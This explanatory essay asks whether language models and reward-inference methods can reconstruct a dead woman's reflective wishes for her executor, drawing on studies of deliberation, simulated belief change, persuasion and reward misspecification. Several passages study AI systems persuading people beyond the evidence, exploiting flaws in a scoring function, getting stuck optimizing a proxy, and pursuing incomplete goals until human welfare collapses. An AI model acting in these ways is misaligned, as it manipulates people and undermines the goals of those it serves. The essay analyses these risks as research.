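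This is a digital twin for medical choices, so the survey results apply to it directly. The personal version meets the objection only if the personal material improves the predictions. In *Funhouse Mirrors*, adding more than 500 personal answers to 14 demographic facts improved them very little. A predictor like that would give the family a group average in what looked like the patient's own choice. Interviews did much better on opinions, so the idea isn't hopeless, but a hospital would need to see the predictor beat the demographic version on treatment choices before relying on it. The hospital would also need to decide how large an improvement is enough, because a wrong prediction can lead to a patient's death.

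Another objection would apply even to a perfect predictor, because some patients may care more about who decides than about whether the decision matches what they would have chosen. A man might want his wife to decide because he trusts her, because she will have to live with the result, or because he would find it cold to leave the decision to a machine. He may know that she could guess wrong and still want her to decide. Following an accurate prediction of his treatment choice would then go against his wish that she decide.

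Defenders of predictors can reply that the tool need only advise the wife, who could ignore it. That answers part of the objection, but a relative who hears that a prediction is 90% certain may not feel free to disagree. The objection also gives the executor a reason to look for anything Ana wrote about who should choose. If she once wrote that her sister should sort everything out when she was gone, that answers the question of who should choose, which comes before any question about the money. A model could predict all 14 of her hidden gifts correctly and still miss this, because none of them tested whom she wanted to choose.

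## Testing whether a predicted reflection is the person's own

The executor can check a model's prediction of who received one of Ana's hidden gifts against her bank statements. But no record can confirm a prediction that she would choose the charity after a calm month with the two essays, because she never had that month. Most living people haven't done this kind of reflection either, and nobody can do the ten-year version in time to check a prediction.

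A method that predicts a person's present answers well may still mispredict what they would conclude on reflection, but three tests can partly check this. Testers can ask living people to reflect, then compare their conclusions with the predictions. They can show someone a predicted verdict and ask whether that person accepts it. They can also rerun the prediction under different conditions to see whether the verdict changes.

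### Having living people reflect

In the most direct test, the builders of a model record its prediction before the person reflects. Nobody can do this with Ana. But if the method worked on living people with similar papers, the executor would have some reason to trust it with hers.

The best-known form of organized reflection is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). Researchers poll a representative sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and poll them again after they have discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts. The results are a reflective verdict for a population. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes them as showing what the whole public would think "under stipulated good conditions", and adds that people must keep questioning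 what those conditions are.

One such experiment brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that a control group answered the same questions without taking part. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed significantly on 22 of 47 proposals, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. NORC, which surveyed the participants, reports in its summary, *America in One Room*, that Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

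These changes may not have lasted. *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a PolicyEd teaching page, includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". That is weak evidence that they did, but anyone testing a prediction would have to decide whether to compare it with the person's answer at the end of the weekend or a year later.

Group averages also don't show how much individuals moved. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied individuals in two large online polls about the metaverse and generative AI, run with Meta. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who agreed more with a proposal beforehand still agreed more afterwards. The table converts their median correlations into the share of pairs that kept their order, which would be 50% if answers were random.

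| Poll | Pairs in the same order after deliberation | Pairs in the same order after only answering twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 71 questions | 62% | 65% |
| 2023, 44 questions | 66% | 69% |

Deliberation reordered people's opinions, but most of the reordering also happened in the control groups. Some of those people may have thought about the questions between surveys, and others may have had no settled opinion about the metaverse. So if someone gives a new answer after reflecting, the reflection may not be the reason. A test of predicted reflection therefore needs a control group too, or changes that would have happened anyway will raise or lower the model's score.

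The other people in the room also matter. In a third poll, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate how far each statement in the discussions supported the proposal, from 0 to 2. Groups whose average was one point higher moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. People who never spoke on that proposal moved the same way, by about 1.2 points. The researchers didn't control what people said, so this doesn't prove that the talk caused the change, but it suggests that a prediction of Ana's verdict has to specify whom she would have talked to.

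### Predicting who will change their mind

The obvious baseline for these predictions is to assume that nobody changes their answer. In a hypothetical example, 100 people answer a yes-or-no question before and after reflecting, and 20 of them switch.

| Prediction | Right about the 80 who stayed | Right about the 20 who switched | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 80 | 0 | 80 |
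| A model that names 20 switchers | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Both score 80%, but only the model has learned anything about reflection. It found 10 of the 20 switchers, whereas picking 20 people at random would find about 4. Testers should therefore report a model's score on the switchers as well as its total score.

Several recent studies have compared language models with people who actually reconsidered their views. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated participants from real survey records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. These participants answered the question, read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took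 a side.

| | Before any information | After reading both sides | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

The models missed the panel's final result by 10 to 29 points, while a prediction that the panel would stay at its starting figure would have missed it by 2. When the simulated participants wrote without seeing anyone else's arguments, their final support was within 9 points of its level after a debate, so a large part of their change wasn't a response to other people.

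All six models could state the real poll's result when the researchers asked them directly. This could have spoiled the test, so Jang and colleagues repeated it with an invented name for the plant, and no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel. The poor results may be partly due to the records, which held only five facts about each person, and to a discussion much thinner than the panel's three days of talks. The committee that ran the poll didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so the study compares only totals.

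Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared individuals in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. In their study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. After reading three Reddit comments on each topic, each person rated the statements again. Six language models then predicted the second ratings.

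When the models had a person's real first rating, their predictions of the second were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, and five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. When they had to guess the first rating from demographic facts, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the second ratings systematically wrong. This is a problem for the executor because a model would need Ana's initial position on a choice between her family and the animals, and her letters don't include it.

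Even when given the real first ratings, the models changed their answers more often than people did, though usually by a smaller amount. Their rankings of how convincing the person would find the three comments had almost no relation to the person's own rankings. A model can therefore come close to someone's verdict without identifying the arguments that convinced them.

Simulated people may also give in too easily. In *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), 2,788 people discussed 107 topics in groups of four and gave their private opinions before and after. On a six-point scale, the spread of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 when Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, simulated them. Training the model on other groups' discussions reduced its drop to 0.06, much closer to the human figure. In one conversation, a participant who thought that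 billionaires controlled mainstream news still thought so in the last round. Before that training, the model's version of this person announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale. A model like that might make it look as if either essay could win Ana over.

Studies like these can expose a bad method, but they cover only short reflections. Pohl and colleagues' participants read three comments per topic, and the Korean panel's discussions lasted three days. Predicting such short reflections correctly would be limited evidence that a method can predict where ten years of philosophy would lead someone. The test also checks only one of the paths a person's reflection might have taken, because someone who has read essay A first can't start over and read essay B first.

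### Asking the person to endorse the verdict

A living person could read the predicted verdict and say whether they accept it, but people can easily accept a false report of their own choice, as the men who defended photographs they hadn't chosen did. This effect, called *choice blindness*, also occurs with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people rate moral statements on a paper survey, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier. Some may have been inattentive or polite, but a test that relied on endorsement would still count them as accepting the reversed statements.

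The problem gets worse if whoever presents the verdict also argues for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Nobody had predicted that these people would change their minds on reflection. An AI that presented someone's supposed reflective verdict just as skillfully might win their agreement whether or not the prediction was right.

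The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a good reflection procedure also gives people information. The people who changed sides may have learned something that would have persuaded them anyway, or they may have faced more claims than they could weigh in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

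What an endorsement shows depends on how often the person would also have endorsed a wrong verdict. Suppose a prediction starts with an even chance of being right. After an endorsement, the chance becomes:

chance it is right = P(endorse if right) / [P(endorse if right) + P(endorse if wrong)]

| Presentation (invented numbers) | Endorses a right verdict | Endorses a wrong verdict | Chance it is right after "yes" | Chance it is right after "no" |
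|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Highly persuasive | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

With a persuasive presenter, a "yes" raises the chance only from 50% to 61%. A "no" is much more informative, because few people would resist a skilled argument for something they really would endorse. (If people tend to scoff at good verdicts at first, like the man set on revenge, a refusal shows less.)

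To estimate how often people endorse wrong verdicts, testers could show some participants the opposite of the predicted verdict, argued equally well. This would require deceiving those participants, and might leave them with opinions they wouldn't otherwise have formed. *DeliberationBench* uses a different comparison, with deliberative polls as the standard for judging how language models influence people's views. If a conversation moves people roughly as balanced deliberation did, that is some evidence that the conversation informed them. But this method compares groups, so it can't show whether a particular person's agreement was their own.

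The executor can't ask Ana, and asking the model of her would show even less. Jang and colleagues gave simulated participants an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. When the label attributed the argument to the participant's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched sides. A model of Ana that reads "you concluded that the charity should have the money" may likewise agree only because the conclusion is attributed to her.

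### Changing conditions that shouldn't matter

The executor can't ask the person, who is dead, but can rerun the prediction. The executor could simulate the calm month with the essays in either order, with a final question that asks about giving the money either to the family or to the charity, and on three different language models, for a total of 12 runs. If the verdict changes with the wording of the final question, the executor shouldn't rely on any single verdict.

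Pohl and colleagues tested wording by showing half of their participants a reversed version of each statement. The wording didn't significantly affect how far real participants changed their minds, but it did affect the results from three of the six models on at least one topic. The people simulated by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points after seeing a statement in favor of it, and by 0.05 after seeing the opposite statement. The corresponding changes among real people were 0.43 and 0.36. Without real people for comparison, we wouldn't know that this instability came from the model.

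Small changes to the instructions can also matter. In separate debates on Korean environmental and family policy, Jang and colleagues found that about half of the simulated participants changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position. A one-line reminder made this much less common in every model. So whether a simulated Ana changes her mind could depend on whether the executor includes such a reminder.

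A stable verdict is more reliable, but it can still be wrong. After the nuclear debate, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, while most of the real panel wanted to resume it. Checking one model's answer against the other five would not have revealed the error.

A very stable prediction may depend too little on the person. In the debates on other policies, one recent model, GPT-6-sol, simulated groups that began unanimously on one side, evenly split, or unanimously on the other. On six of the seven questions, the three kinds of group ended close together, so the participants' starting views had little effect on the outcome. The executor should therefore also change something that *ought* to matter, for instance by swapping Ana's letters for those of a stranger who disliked animals and adored his family. If the model still chooses the charity, her letters had little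 effect on its answer.

The effect of the order of the essays is harder to judge. If the verdict changes with the order, the change may be due to a fault in the model. But Ana might have been just as sensitive to the order when she was alive, in which case an accurate model would reproduce the change. Rerunning the model can't show which explanation is right.

### A dialogue that may shape the values it measures

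So far, the tests have treated the verdict as something that a good enough method could find. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, take the view that in unfamiliar situations people construct their preferences as they think. They built a program that helps them do so and then predicts their judgments. They tried it first on what counts as respectful behavior by a simulated apple picker that shares a field with three others:

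1. The person watches a few examples and explains whether the picker behaves respectfully in each.
2. A language model guesses what the person's judgments depend on and suggests other things to consider. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, give an example in which the person seems to care whether the picker stays in its own orchard. The program asks whether picking up garbage or stealing apples should count too.
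3. The person replies, and can go back and revise the earlier explanations.
4. The program asks about the case it is least sure of.
5. Using the whole conversation, a language model predicts how the person will judge new cases.

A second study used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. In both studies, Blair and colleagues compared the program with a version that collected examples and explanations but skipped the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on each person's own judgments.

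| | Respectful behavior | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on 30 of the person's judgments | 59% | 79% |

The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. The gains are promising but uncertain, especially in the second study, where the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. All the participants came from one university, and the language models were several generations older than today's.

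A more serious difficulty is that participants judged the 50 test cases *after* the dialogue. Blair and colleagues report from interviews that the program's suggestions "actively shaped" what people meant by respect, and five of the 21 reconsidered their definitions after seeing the alternatives. The dialogue may have drawn out values that people already had, but it may also have moved them towards criteria that were in the program's record of the conversation, which would make their later judgments easier to predict. The version without the dialogue had to predict the same judgments without that record.

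To separate these effects, researchers could collect judgments before and after the dialogue and randomly assign people different suggestions. If people came to care about whichever problem they read about, such as garbage or stealing, the program would be helping to form their values. They might welcome that help, as people often do from a good friend. But Ana's papers can't contain the values she would have formed through a conversation she never had.

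### A checklist for a claimed extrapolation

Suppose someone tells the executor that a model has worked out what Ana would have wanted on reflection. These questions would help the executor judge the claim.

| Question | Can the executor answer it for Ana? |
|---|---|
| What information, time, company and stopping point does the prediction assume? | Yes, and someone should write them down before running the model |
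| Has the method predicted verdicts before people reflected, without access to the results? | Only from tests on living people |
| Did it do better than predicting no change, and did it identify who would change? | Only from tests on living people |
| Did those tests include a control group that answered twice without the reflection? | Yes, by reading the studies |
| If people endorsed their verdicts, how often did others endorse the opposite when someone argued for it equally well? | Only from tests on living people |
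| Does the verdict stay the same with different wording and a different language model? | Yes, by rerunning the prediction |
| Does it change when a very different person's papers replace hers? | Yes, by rerunning the prediction |
| Did the instructions or the essays suggest the verdict? | Partly, by reading them and trying alternatives |

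## How accurate a reconstruction must be

A model of Ana could pass every test on that checklist and still be wrong about some of what she wanted. It might exaggerate her love of opera, which would make no difference to the bequest, or misjudge how she felt about her niece, which could change who gets the money. A score such as "72% of answers correct" counts both errors equally. To judge whether the model is good enough, the executor has to estimate the regret of following it, which is how much would be lost, by Ana's own standards, if the money went where the model recommends.

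### Measuring errors by the decisions they lead to

Suppose Ana's real wants were a known reward function, and three models approximated it. Each model's plain distance from it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's numbers and Ana's.

| | Family | Charity | Farm company | Plain distance | STARC distance | Heir chosen | Regret, as a share of the worst possible |
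|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | −11 | | | Family | |
| Doubled | 12 | 10 | −22 | 13.5 | 0 | Family | 0% |
| Near miss | 5 | 6 | −11 | 1.4 | 0.05 | Charity | 6% |
| Faint reversal | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 13.6 | 1 | Farm company | 100% |

The doubled model always makes the choice Ana would, while the faint reversal leaves everything to a company she hated, yet the two are about equally bad by plain distance. The near miss picks the wrong heir, but this matters little because Ana ranked the two heirs almost equally.

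Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that track decisions instead. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison". The version in the table has three steps:

1. Remove whatever can't affect a decision. For a single choice, this means subtracting the average, since adding 100 points to every heir changes nothing. For choices spread over time, it also means ignoring rewards that only move earlier or later with exact compensation, or that shift between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Many reward functions are equivalent in this sense, and c(R) is the one with the smallest overall size.
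2. Divide by that size, so that doubling every number has no effect: s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖.
3. Take half the plain distance between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that it limits regret:

regret / (best possible value − worst possible value) ≤ U × d

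Here U is a constant that depends on the environment. A limit in the other direction has also been proved, so a large distance guarantees that some decision would go badly wrong. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure, EPIC.

The executor can't calculate this distance for Ana, because that would require knowing her real reward function. Even when researchers know both functions, estimates from samples can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, one candidate reward function was equivalent to the true one, so its distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimates still ranked the candidates correctly. The distance is more useful for studying in theory how much a small mistake in the executor's assumptions could distort the inferred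 wants.

### Small mistakes about behavior, large mistakes about wants

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers that question for the field's standard models of behavior, and the results are mostly discouraging.

The observer may be slightly wrong about *what the person does*. Suppose Ana wanted beans more than meat by 0.01 points. Under the odds formula used earlier, with α = 1, she would buy beans 50.25% of the time. If she wanted meat more by the same amount, that would fall to 49.75%. An observer whose count was off by half a percentage point could infer the opposite of what she wanted. Few people have such weak preferences overall, and Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying by itself. But they prove that requiring a reward function to have some minimum size doesn't help. A large reward function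 can consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out, so that every choice depends on a weak preference.

The observer may also misjudge how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a year's delay multiplies the worth of an outcome by 0.94 for Ana, but the observer assumes 0.95. Adding 940 points to a step she can skip, and taking 1,000 points from the step that follows it a year later, doesn't change what Ana does, because 940 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 0. Her behavior therefore can't show whether her wants include these two changes. The observer, however, values them at 940 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −10 points, enough to reverse a choice otherwise decided by 5 points. If both changes were a hundred times larger, the error would be 1,000 points.

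A mistake about *what actions lead to* has a similar effect. Suppose Ana donates to an appeal that has an even chance of success. Her average reward is 0 whether she values success at +100 and failure at −100 or the reverse, so her donations look the same either way. If the observer mistakenly puts the chance of success at 51%, the average becomes +2 under the first set of values and −2 under the second.

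The only harmless mistake is one about how noisy the person's choices are, a result Skalse and Abate take from their earlier work. In the butcher example, meat was worth about 2.5 points more to Ana than beans if α was 1. If α was really 2, the gap was about 1.25 points. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so no decision changes.

| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Smallest STARC distance that anyone can guarantee |
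|---|---|
| What the person does | 1 |
| How much the person discounts the future | 0.5 or more |
| What actions lead to | 0.5 or more |
| How noisy the person's choices are | 0 |

By Skalse and Abate's formula, unrelated reward functions are 0.71 apart, although they describe functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. A distance of 0.5 is still a very large error, equal to the distance between a person's wants and wanting nothing at all.

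These results are worst cases, and a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to prove each one. The theorems about discounting and about the outcomes of actions also allow any reward function, including one that gives Ana 940 points of joy for signing a form and 1,000 points of misery when it takes effect. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions might avoid some of the results, provided the true one isn't ruled out as well. They add that their distance measure is strict, and that a less strict one might allow weaker guarantees. Their measure treats reversing an almost indifferent person's preferences as a total error, although that person would hardly mind.

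### A milder result when wants are simple

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They first present their own worst case. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose wants are far from those the observer infers. The construction distorts the person's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which real biases are unlikely to do.

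Their main result excludes cases like this by assuming that choices respond smoothly to wants. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise never makes it more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. (The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, and c below measures how strongly it holds.) Then, on average:

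squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of behavior

If c is 0.5 and the behavioral error is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the behavioral error halves this limit, so every improvement in the model of the person lowers it.

Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a model of a person affects estimates of that person's goals. They used simulated people who were too impatient, too confident of their control over events, or still learning. They also had 10 real people play a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more realistic.

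In the game, the only unknown about what the player wanted was the landing pad's position, a single number. A program that estimates only that number can't wrongly infer 940 points of joy followed by 1,000 of misery. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one set of wants fits the record best, which sets aside the problem that several sets may fit equally well. They measured errors with a plain distance, and Skalse and Abate criticize that measure for the problem illustrated by the doubled model and the faint reversal.

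Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues that support the same conclusion as the spacecraft game. Wrong models of behavior could cause large errors in the inferred wants, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So the executor's position depends on how many kinds of want the model may attribute to Ana. A small error may ruin the inference if she could have wanted anything. Better evidence should steadily help if the executor considers only a few ordinary wants, but that shortlist is the executor's own assumption and doesn't come from the papers.

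### Choosing the best of many options

An error also costs more when the model has more options to choose from. Suppose the options' true values follow a normal bell curve, and so do the model's estimates. The correlation between estimate and truth is 0.8, which would be excellent by the standards of the digital twins. On average, the best of 100 options is 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical option. The executor can't see the true values, so takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is also 2.51 standard deviations above average, but the option's expected true value is only 0.8 times as much:

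0.8 × 2.51 = 2.01

| Options considered | True value of the best option | True value of the chosen option, normal errors | True value of the chosen option, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, the executor gets 80% of the available value regardless of the number of options. Increasing the number of options from 100 to 10,000 raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.77, but the larger search is still worthwhile because it raises the value obtained from 2.01 to 3.08.

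The last column changes one assumption. For one option in 1,000, the model makes an error so large that it outweighs everything else in the estimate, and the size of the error is unrelated to how good the option is. There is a 90% chance that none of 100 options has such an error, but at least one of 10,000 almost certainly does. The option with the largest error then gets the highest estimate, though on average it is no better than an option picked at random. Errors like these are called *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme mistakes are much more common than a bell curve would predict. When errors are heavy-tailed in this way, searching through more options eventually makes the choice worse.

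Testing may not reveal the problem. If the executor checked the model on 100 options, nine times out of ten they would find a correlation of about 0.8 and see nothing wrong.

When the only options are the family and the charity, even a flawed model is unlikely to do much damage by overrating a bad option. The risk is greater if a program examines 10,000 ways of setting up a trust. One of them might be a sham animal sanctuary that exists mainly to pay salaries to Ana's relatives. The model might score it highly as a gift to both her family and animals, although Ana would have despised it.

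Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment perfectly and pursues a fixed goal with only some information about what people want. They start from the idea that incompetence is fairly safe. A humanoid robot that acts at random falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. They prove that under certain conditions a fixed goal is safe only if it contains a very large amount of information about human preferences. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first ones prove impossible. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks.

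The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of equally valuable outcomes but still rules out inferring the value of one group from another. People's values do allow such inferences. If Ana minded the caging of hens, that is good evidence that she would have minded the caging of ducks. The accuracy actually required could therefore be much lower, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that this kind of generalizing would remove the problem.

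They also prove, more encouragingly, that however little information the goal contains, some goal and some limit on the agent's optimization together do better than acting blindly. Their version limits the agent by penalizing it for moving away from a harmless default. The theorem doesn't determine where to set the limit, but it supports having the executor's program compare a dozen ordinary bequests without letting it invent new ones.

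### Leaving out something she valued

So far the model has included everything Ana cared about, with errors in the numbers, but a model can also omit one of her concerns. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a machine pursues a goal that includes only some of what a person values.

Their example is a system that recommends content to the users of a website. Its designer values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is their sum, but attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If the system's goal includes all four, the best result is 5 of each, since 4 × 5² = 100. If the goal leaves one out, the system can increase the other three by letting the omitted one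 fall to 0.

| Things the goal mentions | Level of each | Level of the rest | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5.00 | | 20.0 |
| Three | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Two | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| One | 10.00 | 0 | 10.0 |

Leaving out one of the four lowers the total by 2.7 points, or 13%. The damage may not show in early results. Suppose the website starts with 2 points each for revenue and quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. (These starting figures are invented.) The goal includes only revenue and quality. The system first uses spare capacity to raise both to 3.74, which brings the total to 19.5. When the spare capacity runs out, it starts to sacrifice diversity and well-being, and the total ends at 14.1, lower than where it began.

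The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, something the goal doesn't mention must be able to fall low enough. Pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal then eventually lowers the person's welfare below any given level, however well the designer chose the things the goal does mention.

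For Ana, the missing item might be her dislike of setting relatives against each other. A model without it could recommend whatever division did most for her family's finances and for animals, even if it caused a ten-year lawsuit, because nothing in the model would count against the lawsuit.

The opposite mistake is to add a value Ana didn't have. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long stretch with none. If the machine also gets even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, it earns the highest average reward by staying there forever. Suppose a trustee's program gives a little credit each year for the size of Ana's savings, because she was always careful with money. It might never pay anything out, although she saved in order to help someone.

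Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine can hold everything the goal doesn't mention at its present level, so that any progress on the goal is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what to hold still. Or the person can keep watching, and change the goal or switch the machine off. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible result. Ana can't watch anything, so the executor has to rely mainly on the first remedy. This means preferring bequests that don't disturb what the model doesn't cover, such as who lives in the family home.

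### Errors that grow during reflection

The executor also wants to put the model through a reflection procedure, and a long one gives a small initial error time to change. Suppose the model starts with an error of 0.01, on a scale where an error of 1 would overturn the verdict. At each step of the reflection, the error either grows or shrinks by 1%:

error after n steps = 0.01 × 1.01ⁿ, or 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ

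| Steps | Error grows 1% a step | Error shrinks 1% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.0037 |
| 250 | 0.12 | 0.00081 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.00007 |

In one model, the error doubles about every 70 steps and reverses the verdict at step 463, while in the other it nearly vanishes. The two models are equally accurate at the start, and their errors differ by only 0.0002 after one step, so a test of Ana's present opinions or of one short reflection could hardly distinguish them.

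An error could plausibly grow or shrink as the person reflects. It tends to grow if each conclusion changes what the person counts as a good reason, as the first essay did for Ana. It tends to shrink if the reflection keeps returning to something that stays the same, such as accurate accounts of the charity's work or a rule Ana firmly held all her life. The rates here are invented, and the tests on living people cover reflections too short to show the real rates.

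Even if each step of reflection shrinks the existing error, the error may not disappear, because the model can also make new mistakes. If each step removes 1% of the existing error and adds 0.001, an error that starts at 0.01 grows until it levels off at 0.1, where the 1% removed equals the 0.001 added. This favors a short reflection unless the executor has a particular reason to think a long one would correct mistakes.

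The executor can learn something about the growth rate without Ana by building two slightly different models, for instance with one unimportant letter left out of the second, and running both through the same month of reflection. If the models end far apart, their errors grow, and the executor shouldn't trust either verdict. Ending close together is mildly reassuring, although both may be drifting in the same wrong direction.

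### Whether human values are fragile

These calculations bear on an older dispute about human values in general. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that getting values almost right may not be enough. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that has all of our values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and fill the future with repetitions of it, and we would see very little worth in that future.

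The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the example shows what happens when a value is missing altogether, and implies little about small errors. She compared values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs don't usually leave out noses. They produce normal-looking faces with slight inaccuracies that nobody minds. She also pointed out that people's values may differ even after long reflection. If a machine's values fell within the human range, the result need not be worse than letting some other human decide.

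Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports Yudkowsky about missing values, and the calculation with normally distributed errors supports Grace about small errors. It is still disputed which kind of error a machine would make and how hard it would search. A program that generates faces produces typical ones. If it searched instead for the image that scored highest as a face, it might well find something strange that, like the sham sanctuary, exploited a flaw in the scoring. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about machines that imitate ordinary human choices than about machines that search for the best possible outcome.

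Her point about the human range also helps with some purposes more than others. Someone worried about the future of humanity might accept the values of any decent person. Ana's executor has to find out whether Ana's own choice was the family or the charity, and a decent person might choose either.

Christiano proposes using a model of a mind, or a description in words, only to define values indirectly, through an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", or to recommend an action such as asking people when the time comes. He considers these targets much less fragile. A model that is wrong about how Ana weighed hens against nieces might still correctly predict that she would have wanted more facts before deciding, or that she would have told the executor to ask her sister.

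The indirect definition makes some errors harmless, since a model can be badly wrong about an answer and still correctly identify whom to consult. But someone must eventually give a verdict. If living people give it, they can notice mistakes and correct them. If a simulated Ana gives it after thinking for centuries, the result depends on whether her errors shrink or grow during that time.

### How sure the executor should be before acting

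No single level of accuracy is enough for every use. Suppose the executor could do nothing for now and leave the savings in a bank account. Acting on the model's verdict brings a gain G over waiting if the verdict is right, and a loss L if it is wrong. Acting is better than waiting when the probability that the verdict is right is greater than:

L / (G + L)

| Use | Example | G | L | Probability needed |
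|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tell the family what Ana would probably have wanted, and why | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Reversible decision | Lend the family three months' rent from the estate | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Irreversible decision | Give everything to the charity | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. Advice needs the least certainty because people can reject it, provided the adviser gives reasons they can check. A reversible decision needs more, and it counts as reversible only if somebody would notice the mistake. Ana can't complain, as a living person would, if the executor gets her wishes wrong, so a mistaken monthly payment may continue for years even though the executor could stop it at any time. An irreversible decision needs the most certainty because waiting would have kept both possibilities open.

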